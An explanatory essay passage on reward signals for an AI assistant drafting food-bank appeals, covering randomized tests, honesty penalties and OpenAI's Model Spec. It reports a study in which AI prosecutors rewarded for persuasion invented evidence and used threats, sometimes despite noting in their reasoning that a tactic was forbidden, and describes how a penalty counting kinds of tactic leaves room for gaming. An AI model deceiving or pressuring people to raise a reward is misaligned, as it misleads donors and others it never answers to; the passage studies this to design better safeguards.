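A randomized test can show whether a developer's chosen signal tracks results. The developer generates several drafts for each user's request, gets ratings for all of them, and sends each draft to a random group of recipients. The developer then calculates the correlation between the drafts' ratings and results within each request. If drafts from different requests were pooled, those for popular charities would have both higher ratings and more gifts, and the correlation would look strong even if ratings couldn't predict which of a charity's drafts would raise more.

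The test should use many drafts. Suppose 5 percent of recipients reply on average, and the true reply rates of the drafts have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With N recipients per draft, chance weakens the true correlation ρ to about

r = ρ × √(N / (N + 1,900)),

and the number of drafts needed to distinguish it from zero is roughly 7.85 / r². If ρ is .25 and each draft goes to 1,900 people, the test needs about 250 drafts and 475,000 recipients. With only 500 people per draft, it needs about 600 drafts but only 300,000 recipients. Sending more drafts to fewer people each is therefore the better use of a mailing list, even though it leaves the developer unsure about every individual draft. No food bank could do this alone, but a company with thousands of users could.

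The developer then has to repeat the test with drafts from the trained assistant, which may exaggerate more than the earlier drafts did. The second test needs raters whose judgments weren't used in training, because the assistant may have learned the first group's tastes.

A lower correlation in the second test may only mean that training has removed all the poor drafts and left ones too alike for anyone to rank. So the developer also has to check for a reversal by comparing average results before and after training.

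Simulated recipients are a risky substitute for real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) compares models' predictions with the clicks that headlines received in real tests, and warns editors against trusting simulated readers. A developer who used the same simulation for training and testing would be especially likely to miss a problem, because any error in the simulation would affect both.

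### Ratings, results and the recipient's interests

The argument for rewarding results is that users ask for help getting them. For example, someone writing a letter to get a refund doesn't much care whether a stranger would admire it.

But the user also has to sign the letter, and may prefer a plain appeal that sounds like the charity to a tearful one that raises more money. Training should not treat this preference as a mistake, and letting the user choose protects it. Ratings are also useful for removing bad drafts, even if they are poor at ranking good ones. The writers in the editing study agreed with the reward model far more often when the gap in scores was large, and the same is probably true of paid raters comparing a sensible email with one that doesn't ask for money.

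Rewarding the assistant based on the user's choice or the results doesn't protect the recipient. A $100 gift counts as a success even if the donor can't afford it, and so does a job offer to someone who can't do the job. Rewarding long-term results helps a little, because a donor who feels cheated may not give again. But it does nothing for a recipient the user will never write to again, which is when the user has the least to lose by overclaiming.

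An outcome reward therefore needs a separate term or limit for honesty. Wei and colleagues' AI prosecutors learned to invent evidence when rewarded for changing a juror's mind. The researchers tried three kinds of remedy on two small models.

The first was to tell the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable and which were not. This reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per trial by 6 percent in one model and 14 percent in the other. Training the models beforehand on 614 honest examples reduced the number further, by up to 45 percent, but the improvement faded once training rewarded them for persuasion again. Sometimes the models' written reasoning indicated that a tactic was forbidden, and they used it anyway.

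The second was a penalty for each kind of unacceptable tactic:

reward = original reward − 0.3 × number of unacceptable kinds of tactic used.

This worked much better. The use of such tactics fell by 57 percent in one model and 55 percent in the other. It fell by 72 and 60 percent when the models had first trained on honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. But the prosecutors became only 26 to 49 percent more persuasive during training, compared with roughly 75 and 130 percent without a penalty.

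Most of the reduction came from pressure and threats, while false claims proved harder to remove. The formula may explain why, though Wei and colleagues didn't test this. It counts kinds of tactic rather than instances, so a prosecutor who has invented one fact can invent five more without further penalty. A tactic also still raises the reward if it moves the juror by more than 30 percentage points. In addition, the same language model played the juror and checked for violations, so a false claim that convinced the juror may have had a good chance of going undetected.

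The third remedy was to train the prosecutor to recognize invented evidence. It became almost perfect at this but still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. Being able to recognize false claims evidently doesn't stop a model from making them when the reward favors them. A developer might get more use out of such a detector by running it separately and discarding any draft it flags.

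Some of the drop in persuasion is desirable, and we should expect it if the penalty works. A prosecutor with weak evidence ought to persuade fewer jurors, and a food bank ought to persuade fewer people if its honest case is weaker than its exaggerated one.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

A developer's published guidelines can also limit which reward signals make sense. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version allows most persuasion on request, including a speech for a political candidate or a one-sided argument for limiting the height of buildings, but forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. For example, the model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it may offer to write one that isn't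 aimed at him personally. Rewarding an assistant for winning votes would give it a constant incentive to break this rule, since tailoring a message to its reader can make it more persuasive.

By default, the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties," and a donor who receives a letter is a third party. Users can override this default with an explicit instruction, in which case stopping a fraudulent appeal depends on other rules, such as the ban on helping with illegal acts and OpenAI's separate usage policies against scams. The default does cover the more common problem of an assistant that invents a figure without being asked.

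Under the guidelines, the model should also act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise" when users ask for criticism of their work. Withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding counts as a lie of omission. The assistant should therefore tell the manager if it suspects that the draft exaggerates, even if the manager would rather hear that the email is ready to send.

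Pointing out false claims is hard to combine with a reward based on the user's approval. A manager who is told that the email's best line is probably false may well press thumbs-down. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its guidelines. It updated them in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that the new version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a wrong figure in the user's request.

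### A signal for the food bank

The best reward for an assistant that writes the food bank's appeals is probably predicted giving over the following year, estimated with a surrogate index from randomized mailings by many charities. The index should include gifts, clicks on the donation page, unsubscribes and complaints. Any draft containing a factual claim that the manager hasn't supplied or confirmed should get no reward, because a false claim that raised enough money could outweigh a penalty. This rule still depends on software that detects such claims.

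Training on gifts alone would be too slow. If 200 charities each mailed 10,000 people, the two million recipients would be enough to test whether one feature of an email, such as naming a particular family, raises gifts by a fifth. With the same mailing, charities could test about 14 features for such an effect on clicks. That is a good reason to include clicks in the prediction, though the headlines full of "shocking" show the risk of rewarding clicks alone. Attitudes towards the charity would be quicker to measure than gifts, but in the petition experiments the conversations that improved attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

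Developers can still use ratings to filter out clumsy drafts before any donor sees them, and to train the assistant while donations are coming in. Ratings used for training should have limited weight, which the developer can set by checking how well they match the actual donations.

The manager has four drafts to choose from this afternoon and can't wait for 200 charities to cooperate. The sensible order is to correct the facts first, then drop any draft that doesn't sound like the food bank, then ask some people on the mailing list whether each remaining email would make them give this week.

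The thank-you letter to the $500 donor needs a different reward signal. Its purpose is to express what the manager feels, so a version that invented a shared memory would be worse even if it increased next year's gift. The best signal here is the manager's own edits, especially the sentences the manager adds.
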